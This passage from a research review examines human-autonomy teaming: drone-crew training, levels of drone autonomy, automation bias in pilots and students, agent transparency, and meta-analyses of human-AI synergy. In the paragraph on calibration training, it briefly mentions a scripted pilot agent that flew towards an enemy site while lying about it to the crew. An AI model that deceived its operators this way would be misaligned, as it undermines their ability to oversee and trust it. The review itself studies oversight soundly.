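To train people for these failures, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) first compared the three most effective and three least effective crews from an earlier experiment, in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*. They concluded that crews overcame automation failures by sharing information promptly, and autonomy failures by persisting with the autonomous pilot until it interpreted them correctly. They then designed a training method for each type of failure.

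Thirty new crews, ten per group, each received one of three kinds of training. In *coordination training*, the simulated machine pilot set an example during a practice mission. It asked crewmates for missing information after 20 seconds instead of the usual 60, and it sent its own information sooner. In *calibration training*, the experimenters warned crews that the pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes. During practice the pilot failed to respond promptly, and a researcher told the crew to resend the message. The control group received ordinary instruction. All the crews then flew five missions with the same standard pilot, and failures began in the second.

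Johnson and colleagues found that crews with coordination training overcame autonomy failures more often than the control group (p = 0.024), but overcame automation failures about as often as the other crews. Crews with calibration training did no better than the control group on either kind of failure. The researchers had expected coordination training to help with automation failures and calibration training to help with autonomy failures.

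Coordination training did improve the exchange of information. The researchers measured this with an *anticipation ratio*, the number of times crew members volunteered information divided by the number of times they requested it. The ratio was higher after coordination training than after either of the other kinds, even though the pilot had demonstrated coordination for only one practice mission.

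Johnson and colleagues suggest that the training made crews quicker at a fixed routine without making them more flexible. For example, when the photographer could no longer send messages to the pilot, the crew had to think of relaying them through the navigator, and speed did not help with that. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. With ten crews per group, the experiment could also easily have missed a moderate benefit.

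Crews with coordination training also handled targets more efficiently than the control group, though not significantly more efficiently than crews with calibration training. The evidence for this gain over the control group is weaker than a p-value of 0.007 would normally indicate, because the analysis seems to have treated hundreds of targets as largely independent evidence about the training, although only 30 crews had received any.

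After five missions, crews given calibration training agreed more strongly than the others with the statement "I trusted the pilot", but a longer questionnaire on the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence showed no significant effect. It is unclear whether their trust was better calibrated. By then the pilot had twice misunderstood its crew and once flown towards an enemy site while lying about it, so the other groups' lower trust may have been more accurate.

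Trust could not have made much difference to performance because only the pilot could steer the drone. A crew that distrusted it could either keep sending messages or give up. A warning about an agent's limits might be more useful to a patrol jet pilot who could respond by taking over a task.

### How much the agents may decide

Designers can also change how much of a decision they give to the agent. Rebensky and colleagues tested this in a task where one person worked with four simulated drones to find a safe route for a convoy. The drones photographed soldiers, who then had to be labelled as friendly, neutral or enemy. After excluding eight people, they analysed data from 41 participants, who each completed a five-minute mission at each of four levels of autonomy.

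In the *manual* condition, the person labelled every target. In the *advice* condition, the drone suggested a label, which the person had to enter. In the *consent* condition, the drone filled in the label and the person confirmed or changed it. In the *veto* condition, the drone filled in and confirmed the label itself, and the person could correct it later. Despite its name, the veto condition is level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the person could not stop the drone before it acted.

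| Average result | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Stress | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Participants who chose a wrong route (of 41) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

People did significantly better, with less workload and stress, when they used consent and veto than when they used manual control or advice. Advice was barely better than no help, perhaps because people still had to do all the clicking. The missions were short and busy, so some of the benefit of consent and veto may have come from saving time at the keyboard rather than from better judgment.

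Consent and veto produced similar percentages of correct targets, but people handled the drones' mistakes differently. In every mission the drones missed two targets and, except in the manual condition, mislabelled two others. Participants most often left wrong labels uncorrected in the veto condition, where they also found the fewest of the missed targets. The case for consent therefore depends on whether the mistakes people leave uncorrected are the serious ones, such as an enemy on the convoy's route labelled as friendly.

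The results for route choice are too sparse to settle this, with only seven wrong choices in 164 missions. Four of those came from the manual condition, in which people had the most work.

Ratings of trust did not differ significantly between the four levels. The researchers treated photographs that participants took themselves as a sign of distrust, and these were most common at the advice and consent levels. But participants also found more of the missed targets at those levels. They may therefore have taken some of the photographs because they had time to back up their teammates, as good team members should.

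This experiment shows how one person supervises several agents, but it can't show how the level of autonomy affects communication between people, such as whether two pilots would each assume the other was checking the drones' labels.

### A robot navigator in search and rescue

In *When robots reshape teams*, Spenceley and Mehta (2026) studied teams searching a virtual burning building for victims. Two participants played a mission commander, who led the search, and a safety officer, who watched for dangerous gas. A navigator knew how to find the victims. Every team worked both with a human navigator, who was secretly a member of the research team, and with a robot navigator, which a hidden experimenter controlled. Both navigators gave the same directions, and only when someone asked for suggestions in a set phrase.

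Teams found an average of 4.7 victims with the human navigator and 4.2 with the robot in each three-minute search. The difference was not significant, but with only 21 or 22 teams (the paper gives both figures), a modest disadvantage could have gone undetected. Mission commanders trusted the robot less than the human, although both gave equivalent help. Safety officers, who dealt with the navigator less, showed no significant difference in trust, and neither group reported a change in workload.

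Teams spent an average of 6.2 seconds stopped when they had the robot, compared with 1.0 second with the human. Spenceley and Mehta define this measure once as time spent standing still to discuss what to do and elsewhere as time without communication, so the result could mean that teams talked more with the robot or that they talked less.

The researchers also recorded the participants' brain activity. The two people's activity was very slightly more synchronised at some points on the scalp when they worked with the robot. Teams with more synchronised activity found fewer victims. The researchers had expected synchrony to predict performance, but the direction was surprising because many earlier studies had linked synchrony to better teamwork. The researchers made many comparisons without correcting for the number, so these findings are mainly useful for deciding what to test next.

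Spenceley and Mehta argue that replacing a person with an equally capable robot changes how the team works. The commanders' lower trust supports this claim, but the evidence that coordination changed is weak. The robot also spoke only when spoken to, which removed much of what a good navigator does. A human rescuer who saw the team heading for a blocked corridor would probably warn them without waiting for the set phrase.

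### Fluent language and anticipation

The software pilot in the drone experiments could understand only limited language. According to *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams*, it understood its own task but did not know in time what its teammates needed. A pilot built on a modern language model would probably not need a message template, but it might still fail to tell the photographer about a change of altitude before the photographer had set the camera.

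Two of the experiments suggest that fluency and anticipation are separate abilities. In the first, every pilot was a fluent human, yet crews who thought the pilot was a machine reportedly planned less. In the training experiment, the pilot's language stayed limited while its timing changed, and the crews later exchanged information better, so better timing can evidently help a crew even when the agent's vocabulary is poor.

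Neither experiment used a fluent machine, so neither shows whether such an agent would anticipate its teammates' needs. Spenceley and Mehta cite recent studies in which teams of several people and an AI performed worse and communicated less than all-human teams, but these results alone don't show why. A direct test would give two crews equally fluent agents, only one of which keeps track of what each person will need next. Researchers could then count how often each agent supplied information before its teammates needed it, and how often it interrupted them with unneeded information.

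### Control, realism and the people who take part

Researchers can isolate causes more easily when they assign crews to conditions at random. If crews with coordination training handle a confused pilot better, the training is a likely cause, because every crew had the same task and the same pilot. If squadrons chose their own training, differences in experience, leadership and equipment could also explain the result.

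O'Neill's warning about student teams with little at stake applies to most of the drone crews, whose members came from in and around Arizona State University and earned $10 an hour. Professional crews might do better because they know their jobs and each other, or worse because they have worked with a reliable agent for so long that they no longer check it.

Crews flew for less than three and a half hours over five missions, and for less than seven hours in the ten-mission experiment. Several of the main findings were trends over that time, such as the fall in requests for information and the decline in success at dealing with autonomy failures. These trends could continue, level off or reverse over the months that a military crew might spend with the same agent.

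The drone experiments also support one another less than independent studies would, because they used the same simulated task and came from overlapping groups of researchers. A peculiarity of that task could affect all of their results. For example, the task required three people to exchange a fixed sequence of messages at every target, which made volunteering information unusually valuable. In a team whose members can work alone for long periods, the same messages might mostly be a distraction.

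In Wizard of Oz studies, a hidden experimenter can produce the same misunderstanding in every crew, more consistently than real software would. But the agent then fails only in ways the researchers have thought of, and larger samples would not remove this limitation. The ACT-R pilot failed in two ways that no one had scripted. It stopped communicating in four missions, and it scored nearly a third lower with human crews than in testing.

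## Experiments with one operator and an automated adviser

Experiments with a single operator show more directly than crew experiments when people check a machine's advice. An operator working alone can check the advice only against the instruments, whereas members of a crew can ask one another about a confusing message from a machine pilot.

### Wrong advice and missing alerts

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make a *commission error* when they follow wrong advice without checking it or despite contrary evidence, such as when a pilot fires at a friendly aircraft because the patrol jet labelled it hostile. They make an *omission error* when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, such as when a pilot overlooks a missile because the jet didn't report it.

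The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, with Mark Burdick of NASA, ran the founding experiments in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one with 80 students. Each student flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint.

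Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed (of 6) | 2.44 | 0.18 |
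| Wrong instructions followed (of 6) | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the automated aid missed 41% of the events it didn't announce, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although they could have caught the mistakes by glancing at the gauges or map.

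The aid still improved the students' overall performance, preventing about 11 errors per student on the events it handled correctly and causing about 6 on the others. They would have been better off without it only if the errors it caused were, on average, more than about 1.8 times as harmful as those it prevented. That could easily be true in a cockpit, where missing one fire matters more than reporting several waypoints late.

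However, the students added almost nothing to the aid's performance. They responded correctly to an average of 88.7 events, and someone who always obeyed the aid would have responded correctly to 88. In the terms used for pooled studies, this is augmentation with hardly any synergy.

### A false fire warning

Airline pilots have much more training and more reason to be careful. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used a simulator to test pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which show most flight information on electronic screens. One automated warning falsely reported an engine fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, although they had five other indicators to check for a fire.

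Shutting down the engine can be rational for a pilot who is unsure, because an airliner can fly on its remaining engine, while an uncontrolled fire can destroy the aircraft. But when the pilots later explained their decisions, some remembered signs of fire that the simulator had never shown. This suggests that they had assumed the other evidence agreed with the warning, rather than weighing the warning against five normal indicators and choosing the safer course.

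Mosier and colleagues also tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt personally accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. It is unclear whether feeling accountable made them careful or whether careful pilots tend to feel accountable.

### Complacency and divided attention

Complacency is insufficient monitoring of a machine that usually works. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained it as a matter of attention. They concluded that it appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one, so they watch the automated task less. They also gave attention a central role in automation bias, since a person may fail to look at contradictory evidence or may look at it without taking it in.

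Checking less is sometimes the right choice. Suppose that a machine is wrong with probability *p*, that missing its error would cost *L*, and that a check costs *c* in time taken from other work. If a check would always catch the error, it is worthwhile only when

p × L > c

If the machine becomes ten times more reliable, *p* falls to a tenth of what it was and fewer checks are worth making. The drop in vigilance that Endsley's automation conundrum predicts can therefore be reasonable. It becomes a bias when the operator checks less than the actual values of *p*, *L* and *c* justify.

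The students in Skitka's experiment underestimated both how many events the aid announced and how often its instructions were right. On average, they thought it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Overestimating the aid therefore does not explain why they checked too little. A trust questionnaire might have shown that they trusted the aid too little, even though they followed most of its wrong instructions.

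Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (correlation 0.66). But Skitka asked about this after the flights, so the students may have been describing how they had used the aid more than why they had used it that way.

Students with the aid followed the target no more accurately than students without it, and they found the work just as difficult. This doesn't fit the attention theory so well, because students who could shift their attention from the gauges to the joystick should have followed the target more accurately. Perhaps reading the aid's announcements used up the attention they saved.

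### Why a second person and more training may not help

Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 96 working in pairs to test whether two people, such as two pilots, would catch errors that one would miss. The pairs made no fewer omission or commission errors than the students who worked alone. Pairs would have an advantage if their members missed events independently. For example, if each member missed 30% of unannounced events, both would miss only 9%.

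The members of a pair were not independent, because both saw the same announcements and each could assume that the other was checking. The experimenters also gave the co-pilots multiplication problems to represent their other duties. A co-pilot who only had to check the aid might have caught more errors, but few real crews could spare someone for that.

In the same experiment, telling students that they must verify every instruction from the aid had no significant effect, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Students who received an explanation of the two kinds of error followed fewer of the six wrong instructions, an average of 2.59 compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training.

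The explanation did not reduce omission errors. One likely reason is that an instruction from the aid gives people an obvious moment to check the gauges, but they have no such cue when the aid fails to announce an event. To avoid omission errors, people have to keep checking the gauges during long periods when it seems unnecessary.

Expertise protects people only unevenly against errors in using automated advice. In a later study, Mosier's group found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, although the less experienced were more likely to follow the suggestions.

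In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier (2009) explains why a pilot's experience might not help. Pilots used to judge height and distance from uncertain cues outside the aircraft, and with practice they learned to recognise when an approach looked right. Pilots of modern aircraft get most of their information from very reliable displays, so much of their job is to check that the displays agree. This takes deliberate, step-by-step reasoning, which is harder when the meaning of a number depends on the system's mode.

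Mosier attributes many, perhaps most, errors of judgment in electronic cockpits to pilots' failure to notice that one piece of information is inconsistent with the rest. The false fire warning was one such inconsistency. If she is right, pilots should probably practise finding contradictions between displays, not just fly more hours in the same cockpit.

### Showing the plan, the reasons and the likely result

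Designers can also make the machine's advice easier to check. In 2014, Jessie Chen and her colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which sets out what an agent should show its operator. Its levels roughly follow Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection.

| Level | What the agent shows | Example from a patrol jet |
|---|---|---|
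| 1 | Its goal, current action and plan | Leaving the patrol area to identify the northern contact |
| 2 | Its reasoning | The contact does not match any scheduled friendly flight |
| 3 | The projected result and its uncertainty | Identification is likely within four minutes; the eastern side will be uncovered until then |

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the model with people who directed several uncrewed vehicles through a computer. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a backup, which participants could choose if they rejected the recommendation. Every participant worked at three levels of transparency, so differences between people could not explain differences between the levels.

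Participants made better decisions and trusted the agent more when it was more transparent. Their workload and response times did not increase, although they had more to read. However, they had only two plans to compare. An operator who also has to work out whether a third plan would be better may take longer and find the work harder.

Military Embedded Systems, a trade publication, reports that across a series of Army experiments on managing several uncrewed vehicles, people with a more transparent agent were better at both accepting correct plans and rejecting incorrect ones. Higher acceptance alone would not show that transparency helps, because people might also be accepting more bad plans. In signal detection terms, the two improvements together point to a higher d′ and not merely a greater readiness to accept advice.

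Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, report that adding information about uncertainty did not increase trust any further. This need not count against the design. If the agent shows which plans are more certain, people should trust those plans more and the others less, so their average trust may stay the same.

### When explanations mislead

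Explanations can also make people accept bad advice. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested AI explanations on tasks such as classifying reviews and answering questions from a law school admission test. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

In a 2016 US Army experiment by Julia Wright, Jessie Chen and colleagues, participants guided a convoy of three vehicles while an agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes. Participants were less complacent when they could see the agent's reasoning. But when the researchers added further information whose relevance was unclear, participants became more complacent again and performed worse.

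In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. They contrast such explanations with designs that prompt people to think critically about the advice and check it independently.

Differences in what the operator can check may help explain the conflicting results. Suppose a patrol jet explains that it is leaving its area because a contact does not match the schedule of friendly flights. A pilot who knows that the schedule has changed can spot the mistake. If an enemy has deceived the jet's sensors, however, the explanation may be consistent with the false data. A detailed explanation then gives the pilot more reason to believe the jet without helping the pilot discover the error.

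### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Laboratory experiments usually involve a few dozen people from one country. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran an online experiment with about 9,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia.

Participants used the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they completed ten test rounds in which these features were partly hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice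 was right.

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learned more about the technology, because a beginner might know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to recognise its limits. They combined each person's knowledge of AI, experience with it and familiarity with it into a single score. After AI advice, people with the lowest score had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer. The chance rose to 25% for people with middle scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest.

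The falling part of the curve is less certain than the rising part because few people had high scores. About three-quarters scored below 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

The curve also measures how often people changed their answers, including when the advice was correct. Participants averaged only 53% correct in the practice rounds, where guessing would give about 50%, so many had little reason to prefer their own judgment to that of an adviser they believed was competent. The experiment therefore shows that a person's background affects their reliance on AI, but the curve doesn't show who relied on it appropriately.

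### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. This time they counted errors, using only the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of these rounds, and members of the public did so in 9.0%. Both figures include rounds in which the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

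Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which they interpret as algorithm aversion, an unwarranted reluctance to use a machine's advice. This figure is probably much too high. The analysis covers 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which each group should have received AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. People who answered correctly and kept their answer after the AI confirmed it would then count as having rejected correct advice.

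This problem doesn't explain the cadets' lower rate of commission errors. Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. The cadets were right 77% of the time in practice, compared with 52% for the public, so they probably had more opportunities to be misled.

Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5%) as when it was described as still being tested (4.6%). The public made almost no distinction (11.7% and 11.4%). Paying attention to test records is a good habit for future officers, but it could not have improved the cadets' accuracy here, because the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, regardless of how they described the adviser.

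Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may have made the cadets more careful, but concede they can't prove it. The cadets also differed from the public in that they all attended one American academy, were more often men, and took the survey three years later, when AI was much more familiar. A stronger test would randomly assign cadets to receive AI training before or after the experiment.

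The experiment could not measure omission errors, because people could change their answers only after receiving advice. If explaining the errors affects cadets as it affected Skitka's students, training might help them reject bad advice but not help them notice what the AI has missed.

### Stakes, practice and rare failures

These experiments isolate the effect of the adviser well, because researchers know the right answer and can give different people the same advice. However, the stakes are much lower than in real operations. Skitka's students took part for course credit, the cadets received bonus points worth 0.1% of their course total, and the pilots who shut down a healthy engine were in no danger. An officer who could kill a civilian might check the advice more carefully, or might check it less because of stress.

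Participants also have little time to learn how the machine behaves. Cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the whole survey, and Skitka's students flew for just over an hour. As with the drone crews, months of practice might change the results.

The most important difference may be how often the machine fails. The aid in Skitka's experiment failed about once every five and a half minutes, whereas a pilot might fly for years without seeing a false fire warning. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Operators' error rates may therefore be lower in the laboratory than with a highly reliable system in service.

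An experiment to find out would have to be long, like a test of Endsley's conundrum. It would also need many participants, because each operator could face only one failure before learning to expect another. Researchers would need roughly 100 operators to estimate, to within 10 percentage points, the share who missed the failure.

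## What reviews and meta-analyses find when results are pooled

One experiment with a few dozen operators rarely settles how well people and machines work together, so researchers pool many experiments. A *narrative review* compares the experiments' findings in words, while a *meta-analysis* calculates an average effect, giving more weight to more precise results.

### Seventy-six studies of teams

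O'Neill and his colleagues limited their narrative review to empirical papers that met their criteria for a team. Of the 76 studies they found, 70 measured performance and 39 measured workload, but only 15 measured coordination and six measured shared mental models. Theories of teaming are largely about coordination, so researchers had tested them less than the number of studies suggests.

Training people and agents to work as a team consistently improved results, and the quality of communication helped more consistently than its frequency. Teams also benefited when their members depended on each other, and they tended to do better when the agent had more autonomy. However, agents were no more useful on very difficult tasks than on easier ones, and teams that included them tended to perform worse than all-human teams. The later drone experiment by Johnson and colleagues somewhat qualifies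 the finding on training, because one of its two training methods did no better than ordinary instruction when the agent or a display failed.

O'Neill's main criticism is that researchers usually changed one factor, such as training, and measured the result without testing how one led to the other. If trained crews score higher, they may be sharing information earlier, trusting the agent more appropriately or benefiting from extra practice. Researchers also almost never studied how teams changed over time.

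The 2026 review by Kargarnovin and colleagues shows the direction of the effects but not their size. The researchers did not formally rate the quality of each study because the methods varied so much, so the number of studies on a topic is a poor guide to how much confidence the findings deserve.

### Whether the pair beats its better member

O'Neill compares mixed teams with all-human teams to find out what happens when a machine replaces a person. An air force needs to know this when it replaces a human wingman with an uncrewed jet. But if it gives a pilot an automated adviser instead, it needs to know whether the pair does better than either would alone.

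Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) addressed this second question with a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They searched 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To be included, an experiment had to measure the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments produced 370 effect sizes because many had several conditions.

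The experiments used different scales, such as accuracy and quality ratings, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to *Hedges' g*:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ is the average score of the human-AI pair, M₂ is the average score it is compared with, and s is the standard deviation of the scores, pooled across the two groups. J corrects for small samples and is approximately 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of participants.

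Suppose human-machine pairs average 80% correct and the better party alone averages 83%, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points and 40 participants. The small-sample correction J is then 0.98 and g is −0.23. If the standard deviation were 6 points, the same three-point loss would give a g of −0.49. The same value of g can therefore correspond to different numbers of mistakes.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
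|---|---|---|
| Pair against the human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of human or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for tasks that require a decision | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for tasks that require creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the human alone beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the human | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

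Vaccaro and colleagues found augmentation but no synergy on average. The figure for augmentation may be too high, because their tests suggested that researchers were more likely to publish experiments in which the pair beat the human. The tests showed no such bias in the comparison with the better party.

Results also varied widely between the experiments behind these averages. In the comparison with the better party, about 98% of the variation came from something other than sampling error, so the average of −0.23 is, on its own, little help in predicting how a particular system will perform.

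The type of task explains some of this variation. In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as text or an image. The gain on creation tasks, based on only 34 effect sizes, was not significantly different from zero, but it differed significantly from the loss on decision tasks. A pilot judging whether a contact is hostile is doing a decision task, the kind on which pairs did worse.

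### When the machine is the stronger partner

The relative strength of the human and the AI made a larger difference. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In identifying fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73% and the pair 69%. In classifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the pair 90%.

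People could have scored 69% on the hotel reviews without any idea of when to trust the AI. Accepting its answer on a random 78% of the reviews and keeping their own on the rest would have given them 0.78 × 73% + 0.22 × 55%, or 69%. Choosing at random between answers that are 73% and 81% accurate can't produce 90% accuracy, so the people classifying birds must have had some idea of when to follow the AI.

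Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when the AI is wrong. This is plausible, but the human-AI pairs may have done well at identifying birds partly because people could check the AI's suggested species against the picture. A fake review may contain no visible clue that it is fake.

Better software can make synergy harder to achieve. If a patrol jet's software identifies aircraft more accurately than the pilot, the pooled results suggest that giving the pilot the final decision will usually make average accuracy lower than if the software worked alone. The pilot would still do better with the software's advice than without it.

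Giving people and AI the parts of the job each does better might avoid this loss, as Fitts's list implies. Only three of the experiments assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance. Their average g was 0.22, not significantly different from zero, so the meta-analysis provides almost no evidence for or against Fitts's central recommendation.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference. Berger, Burton and colleagues (*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, 2026) argue that most participants had no opportunity to learn how to use this information. They recoded all 74 studies and found that participants typically made about 30 judgments in one session, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. An AI that is right 90% of the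 time makes only about three mistakes in 30 judgments, and participants who get no feedback may not notice them.

Ten of the studies did provide outcome feedback, meaning that they told participants the correct answer, usually after each judgment. These studies supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes. Berger and colleagues estimated synergy with and without feedback, using a Bayesian model that also allowed for publication bias:

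| Experiments | g without feedback (95% credible interval) | g with feedback (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| With AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Across all the experiments, the evidence that feedback matters is weak. The Bayes factor was 2.4, which means the results were 2.4 times as likely if feedback made a difference as if it did not. For experiments with explanations, the Bayes factor was 21, which is much stronger evidence, but only 24 effect sizes in that group came from conditions with feedback.

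None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback, so researchers who provided it may also have chosen different tasks or a different AI. Berger and colleagues checked the other factors from the original meta-analysis one at a time, and the results still pointed in the same direction. That makes a simple confound less likely but does not show that feedback caused the improvement.

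Both estimates with feedback are compatible with zero, so feedback may remove the loss without producing synergy. Someone who learns that the AI is usually better can match its score by always deferring to it, but to beat it they have to learn which of its answers are wrong. In three studies with data on individual judgments, participants learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. This is stronger evidence that people learn to defer than that they learn to spot errors.

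Pilots often get worse feedback than these participants did. A pilot who decides not to fire on a contact may never find out whether it was hostile. Simulator training and debriefings could provide some of the missing feedback. Berger and colleagues accept that people will learn less from feedback that is late or unreliable.

### Results from newer experiments

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis mostly predate today's leading language models and often used simple classifiers. Newer experiments showed some sign of better results. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

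*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a larger, self-updating successor to the 2024 meta-analysis, finds that human-machine pairs did better on average than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). That interval overlaps the 2024 one, so the result doesn't show that pairs have become worse, but it does make it harder to blame the lack of synergy entirely on old software.

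The new average for the comparison with humans alone uses 1,955 effect sizes, but only 171 effect sizes also had data on the AI working alone. Most of this research therefore can't show whether adding a human improved on the AI's performance.

Medical evidence is similar. Kargarnovin and colleagues cite a healthcare review which found that AI often improves clinicians' performance, but that the combination rarely beats both the clinician alone and the AI alone. In a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues, cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight. A pair can therefore fall short of its better member because the human underweights the AI's output, as well as because of automation bias.

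### What drives trust in robots

The psychologist Peter Hancock and his colleagues pooled studies of what makes people trust robots, and grouped the possible influences into those related to the robot, the person and the environment. According to *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, their first meta-analysis found that the robot's characteristics, above all its performance, had the strongest association with trust.

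Personal characteristics at first seemed not to affect trust, but later meta-analyses found that they did. *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation* reports that a meta-analysis of trust in automation by Kristin Schaefer and colleagues found an average g of 0.49 for personal factors and 0.53 for factors related to the automation. A later meta-analysis by Hancock's group again found that the robot mattered more than the person, but it also identified significant personal factors, such as satisfaction with the interaction.

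Satisfaction is hard to interpret on that list, since people may be satisfied with a robot because they trust it. The analyses also identify factors associated with higher trust, not with better-calibrated trust. They suggest that a patrol jet's good record will do more for pilots' trust than selecting trusting pilots would.

### More automation and worse takeovers

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it had a higher level of automation or helped at a later stage of the task, for example by choosing an action as well as analysing information.

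Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch's group ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated *Kendall's tau*, which is 1 if two rankings match, −1 if they are opposite and 0 if they show no consistent relationship. More automation was associated with better performance while the machine worked (average tau 0.51) and somewhat lower workload (−0.24). It was also associated with poorer situation awareness (−0.29) and worse performance when the machine broke down and people had to take over (−0.34).

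This resembles Endsley's automation conundrum, although Onnasch's group ranked machines only by how much they did and did not consider reliability. It may also explain why O'Neill found that agents with more autonomy tended to help, since studies in which the agent rarely fails will mostly show the benefits.

The trade-off looked sharpest in six experiments that compared automation for analysing information with automation for choosing actions. Average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for takeovers, but the takeover figure is much less secure because only two of the six experiments measured takeovers. The four-stage model predicts this pattern. If the pattern holds, a designer might reasonably conclude that the pilot should keep choosing what to do.

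The ranking method could also hide real effects in small experiments, because Onnasch's group treated two conditions as tied unless they differed significantly. Tau describes only the order of the results, not the size of the differences, so it can't show how much takeover performance a designer would give up for a given gain in routine performance.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that the conclusion rests mainly on experiments with students doing laboratory tasks. They separately examined the four experiments that did not use students and added one of their own, in which licensed nuclear plant operators used a full-scale simulator. They found little evidence of a consistent effect. In their own experiment, operators even had better situation awareness with more automation.

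Their objection is a good reason not to apply the average to professionals. But only one of the five experiments, the one with air traffic controllers, measured how people took over after the automation failed. It found no effect of the degree of automation, but a single null result can't show that trained crews are unaffected.

### From classification tasks to a cockpit

The synergy experiments resemble work in a cockpit even less. Berger and colleagues classed the setting of all 370 effect sizes as artificial, and participants always had only one task. Without competing tasks, they had less reason to become complacent, so a busy pilot may do worse than the average suggests. However, a professional who has worked with the same jet for months may do better.

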